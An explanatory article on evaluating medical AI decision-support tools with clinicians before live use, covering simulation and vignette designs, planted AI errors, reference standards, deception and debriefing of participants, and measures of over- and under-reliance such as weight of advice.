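# Testing medical AI with clinicians in simulations and written cases before live use

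## What simulation and vignette studies test, and when

Simulation and vignette studies are experiments in which clinicians use an AI tool, or advice that looks as if it came from one, on cases that cannot harm a real patient. The cases range from a paragraph of text on a web page to a mannequin in a working hospital bay. Researchers run these studies to learn what doctors and nurses do with a tool's output, especially when it is wrong, before it can affect anyone's treatment.

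In a simulation suite at Imperial College London, a doctor walks into a mock intensive care room. A mannequin stands in for a patient with sepsis (a severe infection with organ failure) that began in infected, leaking heart valves. The monitor shows a raised blood pressure, and a member of the research team plays a nurse, answering questions from a script. The doctor names a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), for the coming hour. A screen then shows an AI's recommendation of far more noradrenaline. The doctor chooses a final dose and says whether they would stop the AI's dose if it were about to be given automatically.

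In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians work through six cases of this kind, two of them with unsafe advice. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The team wrote the advice themselves instead of using an AI, a method researchers call Wizard-of-Oz advice.

### Why accuracy on stored records is not enough

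The same group had already tested a real sepsis model, the AI Clinician, on a database of past intensive care stays. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions about doses of the same two drugs, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Human clinicians had made one of the four in 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decisions. A version of the model that the team had retrained to avoid these decisions recommended them 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the clinicians. The study did not test what happens when a doctor at the bedside sees one of those recommendations.

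A small experiment is enough to estimate how far a tool's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the people using it. In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues gave 34 medical students in their last two years of training nine written cases, each with a chest X-ray. The students made the right diagnosis in 60% of cases without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. If a tool's advice were right 90% of the time, students who responded to it in the same way would be right in about 78% of cases (0.9 × 81% + 0.1 × 49%). This estimate is rough because the advice named findings on the X-ray and left the diagnosis to the student, and because half of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so students might respond differently to a more reliable tool. Testing a tool alone on stored X-rays could not have produced the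 81% and 49% figures, because it doesn't measure how people respond to advice.

*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, a survey of decision-support algorithms, makes the same main distinction. It separates evaluations that can predict success in the clinic from those that cannot by whether people have to respond to the tool.

### The information value chain

Lyell and colleagues organise the problem using the information value chain, a scheme from the health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera. It has five stages: (1) a clinician interacts with the tool; (2) the clinician receives information from it, alongside the patient's history, the examination and other tests; (3) the clinician makes a decision about diagnosis or management; (4) the decision changes the care; and (5) the changed care improves the patient's outcome. Effects diminish along the chain because a doctor may read a correct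 finding without changing their decision, a new diagnosis may lead to the same treatment, and a new treatment may not help the patient.

Experimenters intervene near the start of the chain. They can vary the interaction by providing the tool for only some cases, or vary the information by changing how the advice looks or whether it is correct. They then measure the clinician's decision and the care the clinician gives or intends to give. In the intensive care scene, the doctor's revised dose is the decision, and the answer about stopping the automatic dose is a statement of intended care. Experimenters cannot measure the outcome, because a dose has no real effect on a mannequin. They could program its blood pressure to respond to a bad dose, but that response would reflect their own assumptions about the dose's effects.

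Researchers score each decision against a reference standard, which stands in for the outcome. For the students' X-rays, the standard was a set of diagnoses that a radiologist had checked. Sepsis dosing has no agreed right answer, so the Imperial team had to rely on intensive care specialists to confirm that most clinicians would find the unsafe doses inappropriate. A simulation can therefore show that a tool moves decisions towards the reference standard, but whether patients gain from that depends on how good the standard is. Lyell and colleagues add that a tool may be worth having even if it changes no decisions, because it saves time or mental effort, which a simulation can also measure.

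### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong. Researchers often call this automation bias when the cause is undue deference to a machine. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. A study that measures only one of these errors can be badly misleading, since a doctor who refuses every recommendation shows no over-reliance but gets no benefit from the tool.

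Error rates alone do not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, students were wrong in 51% of cases when the advice was wrong, but they were also wrong in 40% of cases with no advice, so the bad advice accounts for about 11 percentage points. When the advice was correct, they still missed 19% of diagnoses. Some of that may be under-reliance, and some may come from students who accepted the finding on the X-ray but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The intensive care physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which may not all be under-reliance because two competent specialists can prefer quite different doses for the same patient.

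To measure clinicians' over-reliance on AI well, researchers need cases where they know the AI's advice is wrong, and the surest way to get them is to insert the errors deliberately. The strongest reason to use simulations and written cases is that nobody could do this in live care. That reason applies to the cheapest studies as much as to the most elaborate.

### Forms of simulation, from the written case to the ward

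A vignette study presents a patient's case on paper or on a screen. In Lyell and colleagues' study, students used an online platform that showed a short case history, an X-ray in a viewer like those used in hospitals, and advice in a second window. Participants can do this remotely, which makes recruitment easier, and researchers can randomly assign good advice, bad advice or none to each case. However, vignettes leave out interruptions and the chance to examine the patient, and whoever wrote the vignette has already decided which facts matter.

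In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images with and without AI. Because each image has a known diagnosis, researchers can calculate sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that readers catch) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that they clear). The test closely resembles the everyday work of radiologists, who report on images. It is less realistic for general physicians, who use X-rays to decide what to do for a patient, because the study involves no patient.

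In "near-live" simulation, an actor plays the patient and, in the fullest version, the clinician uses the tool inside a working record system. *Design and implementation of electronic health record integrated clinical prediction rules (iCPR)* describes such sessions for a set of risk calculators built into the record. Eight primary care clinicians each spent 25 to 45 minutes in a clinic office with an actor playing a patient with a sore throat or pneumonia, and commented aloud as they worked through the tool. The team then changed the wording and format of the alerts and removed some drug orders from the linked order lists. Eight clinicians are enough to find a confusing alert, but far too few to estimate how often clinicians follow a wrong one.

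Helenason, Ekström and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system*, tested one melanoma detector in both a reader study and a near-live simulation. In the reader study, 25 primary care physicians judged 18 magnified photographs of skin lesions, nine without AI advice and nine others with it. They were more accurate with the advice, though an easier second set of photographs would have produced the same pattern. In the near-live sessions, 15 physicians at five Swedish health centres used a phone with an attached skin magnifier to examine a simulated patient. Several had trouble with the magnifier. One complained that the phone spun round when they adjusted the focus, and also doubted they could dismiss a suspicious-looking lesion just because the AI classified it as benign. The reader study could not have exposed the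 focusing problem because its photographs had already been taken. The near-live sessions still omitted part of a normal consultation because the prototype had no link to the patient record. Some of the researchers worked for the developer.

High-fidelity simulation adds realistic equipment and, usually, other people. Alarms sound, the doctor can examine the mannequin, and researchers can record where the doctor looks or have the nurse disagree with the doctor. They can also stage events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *How to co-design a prototype of a clinical practice tool* cites this advantage in describing tests of a maternity tool with 52 staff from five British units. Simulation is slow, however. Each physician in the Imperial study had to attend in person for about an hour and made decisions on only six patients. The team also acknowledges that its suite lacked the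 time pressure and competing priorities of a real unit.

In situ simulation moves the case into the real clinical area, with the staff and equipment that normally work there. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* did not involve AI, but it illustrates the setup. It used an infant mannequin in a cot on a children's intensive care unit, with a feeding pump, oxygen and a drip attached, and an experienced nurse from that specialty followed a script. The participants already knew the room. In *Reframing simulation as an implementation strategy*, Sanseau, Adema and colleagues (2026) say this form matches real conditions most closely. They argue that rehearsing a new process reveals hidden hazards, such as awkward order screens or failures of communication, before the process goes live. However, participants, facilitators and equipment have to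 be brought together for each session, and a busy ward makes it hard to give every participant the same test.

How realistic a test should be depends on what the team wants to learn. Several hundred vignettes will give a more precise estimate of how often clinicians accept a wrong diagnosis than a dozen morning sessions with a mannequin. But vignettes can't show whether anyone on the ward will notice the alert.

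### The silent trial and the order of testing

All these forms belong between validation on stored records and live use. The silent trial also belongs there and is easy to confuse with them. In a silent trial, the AI runs on data from real incoming patients, but the people treating them don't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" among its other names. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at a children's hospital. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over the first half of 2024. The team stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

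A silent trial runs on real admissions, with missing values, late results and the hospital's true mix of patients, which scripted cases reproduce poorly. But clinicians don't see the software's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that hiding the output removed any risk of automation bias during its evaluation, but this also meant the evaluation could not show how much automation bias to expect afterwards. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found 75 silent trials, most of which reported technical measures of accuracy, with much less on how people and software interact. A simulation tests the next step in the value chain, which is what clinicians decide once they have the information that a silent trial checks.

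A silent trial usually comes before simulation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for instance, sets out six stages: development on past data, validation at other sites and times, a silent trial, early studies of clinical impact and human factors, a randomised trial, and surveillance after release. Simulation can come earlier, because researchers can write the advice before a finished model exists. However, they then test clinicians on imagined errors rather than the model's actual errors, which a silent trial could have revealed.

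Many developers seem to skip testing with simulations and written cases, even as regulators take more interest in how clinicians and AI perform together. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) examined how 20 studies had evaluated AI tools for emergency departments. Seven relied on stored records alone, and one used simulation. The search was for studies of implementation, so it would have missed some laboratory experiments, but one in 20 is still a strikingly small share.

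### Kidney-injury alerts: a possible harm seen only in live care

A trial of a much simpler tool shows what can happen to patients in live use, which simulation cannot show. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that alerted clinicians when a patient's kidney function had dropped suddenly. It used a fixed rule based on creatinine, a waste product measured in the blood, and no machine learning. The team randomly assigned 6,030 adult inpatients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to usual care with or without the alert. An ethics board waived consent because it judged that an alert carried minimal risk.

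Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death. No harm was seen in the four teaching hospitals. In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 patients between them, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group, a relative risk of 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). Deaths, rather than dialysis or worsening kidney injury, accounted for the difference in outcomes there.

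The evidence is not strong enough to say that the alert worsened outcomes, as later writers sometimes do, including Festor and colleagues in 2025. The original researchers had planned to look at each hospital separately, but they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. They call the finding hypothesis generating and consider it premature to blame non-teaching status. However, they also think chance is an unlikely explanation, and the excess of deaths shrank but did not disappear when they adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start.

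Nobody has explained the deaths. Clinicians who saw the alert ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients, compared with 34.8% among those who did not see it. Too much fluid can harm, but the extra fluid did not account for the deaths, and neither did the burden of other alerts or the type of clinician who received this one. A simulation of the same pop-up would probably have recorded a few more fluid orders and urine tests, and could reasonably have been reported as a modest success.

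## Building the cases and the AI advice

Before a simulation or vignette study begins, researchers have to prepare the cases, decide what counts as a right answer to each, and produce the AI's advice, including its mistakes. These choices strongly influence the result. If the mistakes are absurd, clinicians will catch nearly all of them and the tool will look safe.

### The case

Researchers can take cases from real records or invent them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, used real mammograms from 2017 to 2019 to test whether a supposed AI system could mislead 27 radiologists. Real images include the imperfections seen in practice, and the patient's later course may confirm the diagnosis. But an archive may not contain the combination of age, symptoms and findings that an experiment needs.

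Inventing cases solves that problem. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had the language model GPT-4 Turbo write 15 breast-imaging cases: five benign, five intermediate and five malignant. A typical prompt specified a plausible benign case in a 42-year-old premenopausal woman, with her history and scan findings. Two radiologists then reviewed every case together and edited where necessary. The cases described scans in words and included no images, so the 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) had to decide what to do about a lump but didn't have to find it. A case written to be benign may also be tidier than a real benign case, in which some findings suggest malignancy.

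*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an extreme design in which the researchers made up the clinical setting, the classification task, the tissue images and the AI. They did so partly for ethical reasons and partly so that nobody could use prior knowledge. This isolates the effect of the advice, but it also means participants can't use the medical knowledge that would help a clinician catch a mistake.

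How much context a case needs depends on the decision being tested. Lyell and colleagues argue that a scenario need only reproduce the essentials of the task, but participants must have the information and tools they would expect at work. For a chest X-ray, that means the patient's main complaint and a viewer that can zoom and adjust the image. Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021), in *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, advise researchers to base cases on real data, clinical expertise and guidelines. Few of the 21 vignette studies they reviewed had checked whether clinicians found the cases credible.

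The difficulty of the cases needs as much care. They should be hard enough that clinicians get some wrong unaided, since otherwise good advice cannot help them, but not so hard that clinicians get nearly all of them wrong and bad advice can do little further damage. In the breast-imaging study, junior residents put malignant cases in the right category only 44% of the time even when the AI's estimate was correct. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues accept that part of the residents' poor performance may reflect a lack of skill rather than the AI's influence.

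Cases with wrong advice must also be no harder than cases with right advice. The breast-imaging team wrote a right and a wrong estimate for every case and made two survey forms, so that a case with the right estimate on one form had the wrong estimate on the other. Each resident got one form at random, so nobody saw a case twice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, the researchers split 42 cases into two series that they expected to be about equally hard, but they did not formally match them. Participants rated the difficulty of each case as they went.

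A pilot with clinicians who will not take part in the study can reveal unclear or unbelievable cases. In the Imperial College intensive care simulation, three doctors on the research team wrote six cases with common causes of sepsis, such as pneumonia and a perforated bowel. In a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the team's ratings of advice as safe or unsafe. Those doctors belonged to the college's own critical care research group, and doctors from outside it might have agreed less.

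*Design, validation and piloting of clinical vignettes* describes a wider check of written cases about intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Specialists in Spain, Chile and the United States reviewed the cases, and the team ended up with a separate set for each country. The specialists also said they would respond to the cases as they would in real life, but this is weak evidence because people do not always predict their own behaviour well. Hillen, Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Development of GROVE*, a reporting guideline for vignette experiments, want researchers to state who took part in the pilot, what changed as a result, and whether the eventual participants found the cases realistic.

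### The reference standard

A confirmed diagnosis, from a tissue sample or from what later happened to the patient, is the most reliable standard for judging whether a disease was present. It is less useful for judging treatment decisions, on which competent doctors can differ. Lyell and colleagues suggest scoring these against clinical guidelines. Other researchers can easily repeat this scoring, but there are many situations that guidelines don't settle, and a doctor who departs from a guideline for a good reason will lose marks.

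An invented patient has no tissue to examine, so expert opinion is the only standard available. In the breast-imaging study, the two radiologists who planned and edited the cases also set the right answers, so "accuracy" there means agreement with them. One had 23 years of experience in breast radiology and the other had four. A separate panel, shown the cases without the intended answers, could have tested whether other specialists would reach the same conclusions.

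Experts often disagree, sometimes by a lot. In an analysis by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive care physicians who had not yet seen any advice chose fluid rates that differed from the group's average for the same patient by a mean of 217 ml an hour. Counting only one exact rate as correct would have meant marking most of them wrong.

Researchers can accept a range of answers as correct. The breast-imaging team used BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings, and counted an answer as right if it fell in the same broad group as the reference (categories 1 and 2, category 3, or categories 4 and 5). This is fairer to the clinician, but advice can then change a decision within a group without changing the score. Researchers can also have an expert panel score the decisions, as some have done with written sepsis cases. The Imperial team needed only a line between safe and unsafe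 doses, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. Researchers can also drop the contested cases, which makes scoring easy but removes the patients for whom a doctor might most want advice.

### A working model or Wizard-of-Oz advice

With output from a working model, clinicians face the mistakes they would meet in practice, but researchers can't choose those mistakes. A good model may make very few on a small set of cases, and they may fall on the hardest cases, which clinicians would also get wrong unaided. With Wizard-of-Oz advice, researchers can give some clinicians right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, so the difference between the two groups' answers measures the effect of the advice.

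The simulated AI must be convincing to participants. The Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* includes images of the interface from the mammography experiment, with a screen for loading the mammogram, another for the supposed analysis, and a heatmap that the radiologist could turn off. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, and that the results therefore describe how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use.

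Invented errors may not resemble a model's errors. Jansen and Colombo (2022), in *Wizard of Errors*, had ten design students simulate an image-recognition system for a kitchen worktop. As each ingredient appeared on video, a student chose either the correct label or an error, and set a confidence score. The students mostly picked errors that made sense to a person, such as confusing sugar with salt, and hardly ever picked wild ones, such as calling sugar a carrot. They also gave their wrong answers lower confidence scores, whereas a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. The students chose errors on the spot, which is very different from a clinical team writing advice over weeks and having specialists check it. But all ten had used machine learning in their own projects, and their simulated errors still differed from a real model's in these ways.

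How people respond to AI advice depends partly on the kind of errors the AI makes. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) reports experiments with 901 people that compared equally accurate decision aids. Some of the aids failed on questions that most people get wrong, and others on questions that most people get right. None of the tasks was medical; participants guessed people's ages, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. When an aid disagreed with them, participants were more likely to change their answer if its errors resembled human ones. A study whose planted errors closely resemble human ones might therefore overstate how readily clinicians defer to a real model. But the aids with less human errors disagreed with people more often and had more influence overall, so the direction of the bias is hard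 to predict.

Explanations are harder to fake than recommendations. The Imperial team showed the same explanations for a patient whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, because varying them would have required several more experimental groups. The explanation for an unsafe dose therefore contained no extra flaw for a doctor to find. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes ten cases in which doctors saw a working model's insulin dose with a scrambled explanation. The researchers scrambled each explanation by randomly re-pairing the patient's features with their supposed contributions to the dose. Experts checked that no scrambled explanation fit a rare but plausible patient.

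If the model already exists, a team could also collect its real mistakes, then show each mistake to some participants and the correct advice for the same case to others. This would keep most of the control that researchers have with Wizard-of-Oz advice.

### Planting the errors

The Imperial team made the unsafe doses extreme on purpose. Nagendran and colleagues explain that they wanted a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have stopped a larger share of these doses than they would have with subtler errors. In the breast-imaging study, the wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41.

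Other teams aim for errors that a clinician has to check. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a chest X-ray experiment, the researchers reversed the correct recommendation but tried to keep the result plausible. The false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included a funnel-shaped widening at the start of a branch and an artery that splits and rejoins, both anatomical variants that a reader could mistake for an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall). A study also needs enough false alarms and enough misses to report them separately, because a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary test and a missed tumour to late treatment.

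Some studies plant no errors in the AI advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which a mock-up algorithm gave only correct advice, a choice the researchers made to keep the study short. This is a limitation, which they acknowledge, because participants who weighed the advice carefully would have got the same score as participants who accepted everything.

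At the other extreme, planted errors are usually far more common than a useful tool's errors would be:

| Study | Wrong advice | Placing of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* | 11 of 21 cases (52%) | Cases 5 and 6, then mixed with correct advice |
| Lyell and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases with advice (50%) | Random allocation of cases to right, wrong or no advice |
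| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half of 15 cases | Random order |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 cases (33%) | Never the first case |
| *Eye-Tracking Evidence* | 6 of 24 cases (25%) | Two in each block of eight |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 cases (24%) | None in the first ten |

Studies include extra AI errors mostly to limit the number of cases each reader must review. If the tool errs 5% of the time, researchers would need 240 cases per reader to show each one 12 mistakes. But people who keep seeing errors may become more suspicious, so their behaviour does not transfer directly to a tool that is rarely wrong.

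Many studies begin with correct advice because a mistake in the first case could put participants off the tool for the rest of the session. The first Imperial case was always safe, both to establish some trust and to let the physician get used to the room. After that, the order of the unsafe doses varied between physicians. The ten correct mammograms at the start of the Dratsch experiment served the same purpose, but they also taught readers to trust a tool whose accuracy then dropped to 70% without warning. In the pilot with mostly nurses, participants learned after every case whether the advice had been correct. That suits a study of how trust rises and falls, but clinicians on a ward rarely find out so soon.

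The AI's errors can also follow a pattern instead of being random, so that clinicians can learn when to expect them. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), a non-medical study, the simulated AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. This let the researchers distinguish noticing that the AI was sometimes wrong from working out when it was wrong. Real models often fail on unfamiliar or poor-quality data, so a medical version might place all the errors on blurred X-rays.

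### What participants know, deception and debriefing

A statement about the tool's reliability is part of the experiment, because it affects how much participants trust the advice. The Imperial team told physicians that the AI had done well in several tests on past data but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively, on new patients. This description fits many real tools, although no tool produced the advice on the screen. The researchers in the eye-tracking X-ray experiment did not tell participants how accurate the AI was or how many errors to expect.

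Some concealment is hard to avoid. Sheringham and colleagues point out that few people will volunteer behaviour they recognise as poor, and that participants can guess a study's purpose from details as small as the funder's name. A doctor who knows the study is about following bad advice will look for bad advice. In Wizard-of-Oz studies, researchers go beyond concealment and tell participants something false about where the advice came from.

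*To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, a paper on an experiment that tested bystanders' reactions to staged signs of sexual assault, describes the dispute over deceiving participants. Critics argue that people can't fully consent to a study without knowing what it is, and that discovering the truth can hurt their feelings and self-esteem. Defenders accept deception if the question matters, no honest method can answer it, and researchers reveal the truth as soon as possible and let participants withdraw afterwards. Wizard-of-Oz studies with clinicians arguably meet the first two conditions, since planting errors in live care would be unacceptable. The most likely harm is embarrassment, which could be sharp for a senior doctor who has just approved a dangerous dose.

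One compromise is to ask participants to consent to being deceived. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, a trial of online therapy, participants agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about some aspects of their treatment. Afterwards the team offered to tell everyone whether an AI or a therapist had written their feedback, and only about 20% wanted to know. In a study of over-reliance, however, such a warning may make clinicians suspicious.

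Researchers also need to know whether the deception worked. In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, a hidden operator played an "AI physician", and the team measured how credible participants found the situation before telling them the truth at the debriefing. Without such a check, a low rate of following wrong advice might only mean that participants never believed the AI was real.

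Debriefing protects people's later judgement as well as their dignity. The Imperial team told all the physicians that the advice was synthetic, so that the experience would not affect their view of real AI systems. Participants may also need the right answers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased tool went on making its errors without it. A trainee who has accepted a false finding on an X-ray should not leave believing it. One practical drawback of prompt debriefing is that a doctor can reveal the secret to a colleague who has yet to take part.

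### The Macquarie chest X-ray study from start to finish

The study by Lyell and colleagues began as a student research project at Macquarie University in Australia, and two of its five authors were medical students there. The team chose students as participants because people still building expertise benefit most from a tool that reads X-rays, and may also be least able to notice when it is wrong. The participants' average age was 25.

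Two of the nine X-rays were normal. The others showed signs of conditions the students had learned to recognise, including pneumonia, a collapsed lung, heart failure and an inhaled object. The radiologist who checked the reference diagnoses also validated the scenarios.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote two sets of Wizard-of-Oz advice. The correct set listed findings related to the true diagnosis. The incorrect set left those out and listed plausible findings that were not there. Incorrect advice on an abnormal X-ray therefore combined a missed finding with a false alarm, so the results cannot show which did more harm.

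Each student had three scenarios with correct advice, three with incorrect advice and three with none. The researchers randomly assigned scenarios to these conditions. In the scenarios without advice, students saw a message that decision support was not available for this patient. The researchers told students to take the same care as with a real patient and to always double-check the tool. They also warned that it had "occasionally" been incorrect, which was an understatement because half of its advice in the study was wrong.

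A scenario had three steps. The student read the description and gave a provisional diagnosis, then saw the X-ray and the advice together and gave a final diagnosis, and finally answered questions about trust, reliance and mental effort. Because the student saw the X-ray and the advice at the same time, either could have changed the diagnosis. The scenarios without advice show the effect of the X-ray alone. The researchers debriefed the students afterwards.

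Accuracy was 60% without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. Each figure is based on 102 answers (34 students with three scenarios each), so the fall of 11 percentage points with incorrect advice amounts to about 11 diagnoses. Lyell and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent puts the gain from correct advice between 9 and 33 points, and the effect of incorrect advice between a loss of 25 points and a gain of 3. The evidence that correct advice helped is therefore fairly strong, but the apparent harm from incorrect advice could be due to chance. The warning may have reduced the harm by prompting students to check, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

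## Measuring how advice changes a decision

Researchers have to choose what to compare an advised decision with. They can use other clinicians' decisions on the same case without advice, the same clinician's decisions on other cases, or what the same clinician intended to do just before seeing the advice. This choice limits what researchers can conclude, and asking clinicians for a decision before they see the advice can change how they respond to it.

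### Three designs

In a separate-groups design, some clinicians work with AI advice and others without it. If they are assigned at random, the difference between the groups' answers to the same cases estimates the average effect of the advice. Nobody answers a case twice, so clinicians can see the advice just as the real tool would present it. But doctors differ a lot from one another, and a few unusually cautious ones in a small group can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the tool. This design also can't show which individual decisions the advice changed.

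In a crossover study, each clinician works both with and without advice. This removes much of the noise caused by differences between clinicians, because a cautious doctor is cautious in both conditions. But the clinician must either see different cases in the two conditions, as the Macquarie students did, or see the same cases again and perhaps remember them. And if everyone works without advice first, any improvement from practice will look like a benefit of the AI.

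In a two-step study, the clinician records a decision, sees the advice, and then confirms or changes the decision. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, and it is now the most common design in research on reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used two or more steps and 20 tested laypeople or other novices. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that recording the person's own prediction lets researchers compare the final decisions with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two.

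Two-step studies show when a doctor changes an answer, but the advice may not have caused the change. A doctor who is asked the same question twice may reconsider even without advice. In some cases, asking the question twice without giving advice would show how often this happens.

For yes-or-no decisions, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) gave participants advice only when it contradicted their first answer, because none of the ten students in a pilot had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but participants learn that any advice they see will contradict their answer. They also miss the confirmations that might build trust in a real tool.

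### How a first answer can reduce reliance

People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present, with help from a model the company was considering using. Eleven saw the model's output alongside the image, while the other eight had to record their own answers before seeing it.

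The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of the answers that had differed from the model's. When the model flagged a finding, they marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the group that saw the output at once. They agreed less often with both correct and incorrect advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, they were right 66% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 62% in the other group, and 94% of the time when the model was right, compared with 96%.

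These gaps are small, and five of the 24 radiologists originally selected did not complete the task. The earlier experiments with laypeople that Fogliato and colleagues review had mixed results. One found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, and another found no difference. Still, an effect in this direction is plausible, since reopening a finished case takes effort and changing an answer means admitting a mistake.

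A two-step study may therefore underestimate how often clinicians will follow a tool that shows its advice immediately. It is the realistic test for a tool that withholds its advice until the clinician has answered.

### Weight of advice

For a numerical decision such as a dose, researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that a person moves:

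weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor plans to give noradrenaline at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, an AI recommends 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.15. The weight of advice is the doctor's change in dose divided by the gap between the plan and the recommendation, or 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor kept the original dose, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted the AI's recommendation.

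*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts this with the switch fraction, the share of first answers that people abandon for the AI's answer. The switch fraction suits a choice between diagnoses, but for doses it would not count the doctor above, who moved towards the advice without adopting it.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It is unreliable when the two are close. Suppose two doctors both start with a dose of 0.10 and are advised to give 0.11. If one settles on 0.12, that doctor's weight is 2. If the other settles on 0.09, the weight is −1. Both barely changed the dose, yet their weights would strongly affect an average.

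Researchers usually deal with this by trimming the data. For its non-medical forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) dropped rounds where the gap was under five units, then set any remaining ratios below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. The average weights were then 0.38 and 0.41 for two AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert. Setting negative ratios to 0 means that someone who moved away from the advice is counted as having ignored it.

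The average weight also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose one decision has a gap of 0.02 and the doctor moves the whole way, while another has a gap of 0.40 and the doctor moves by 0.04. The two weights are 1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.55. Fitting a single line to both decisions by least squares gives a weight of about 0.10, because the larger gap has much more influence on the fit. A mean of 0.5 could come from doctors who all moved halfway toward the advice, or from a group in which half adopted it and half ignored it.

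The weight of advice also does not measure danger. In the Imperial College simulation, Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though the physicians stopped the unsafe ones far more often. This may be partly because the same weight can lead to very different final doses. A doctor who starts at a dose of 0.10 and gives the advice a weight of 0.25 will end at 0.11 if the AI recommends 0.14, but at 0.30 if it recommends 0.90. A safety study therefore needs to report the final doses as well as the weights.

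### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Yes-or-no decisions need a different method. Suppose a group of clinicians makes 100 decisions about whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with advice from an AI that is right 80 times. The numbers here are invented:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | 64 | 8 |
| Clinician rejected it | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that clinicians followed, 8 / 20 = 40%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they rejected, 16 / 80 = 20%. Their final decisions were right 76 times (64 + 12), compared with 80 for the AI alone.

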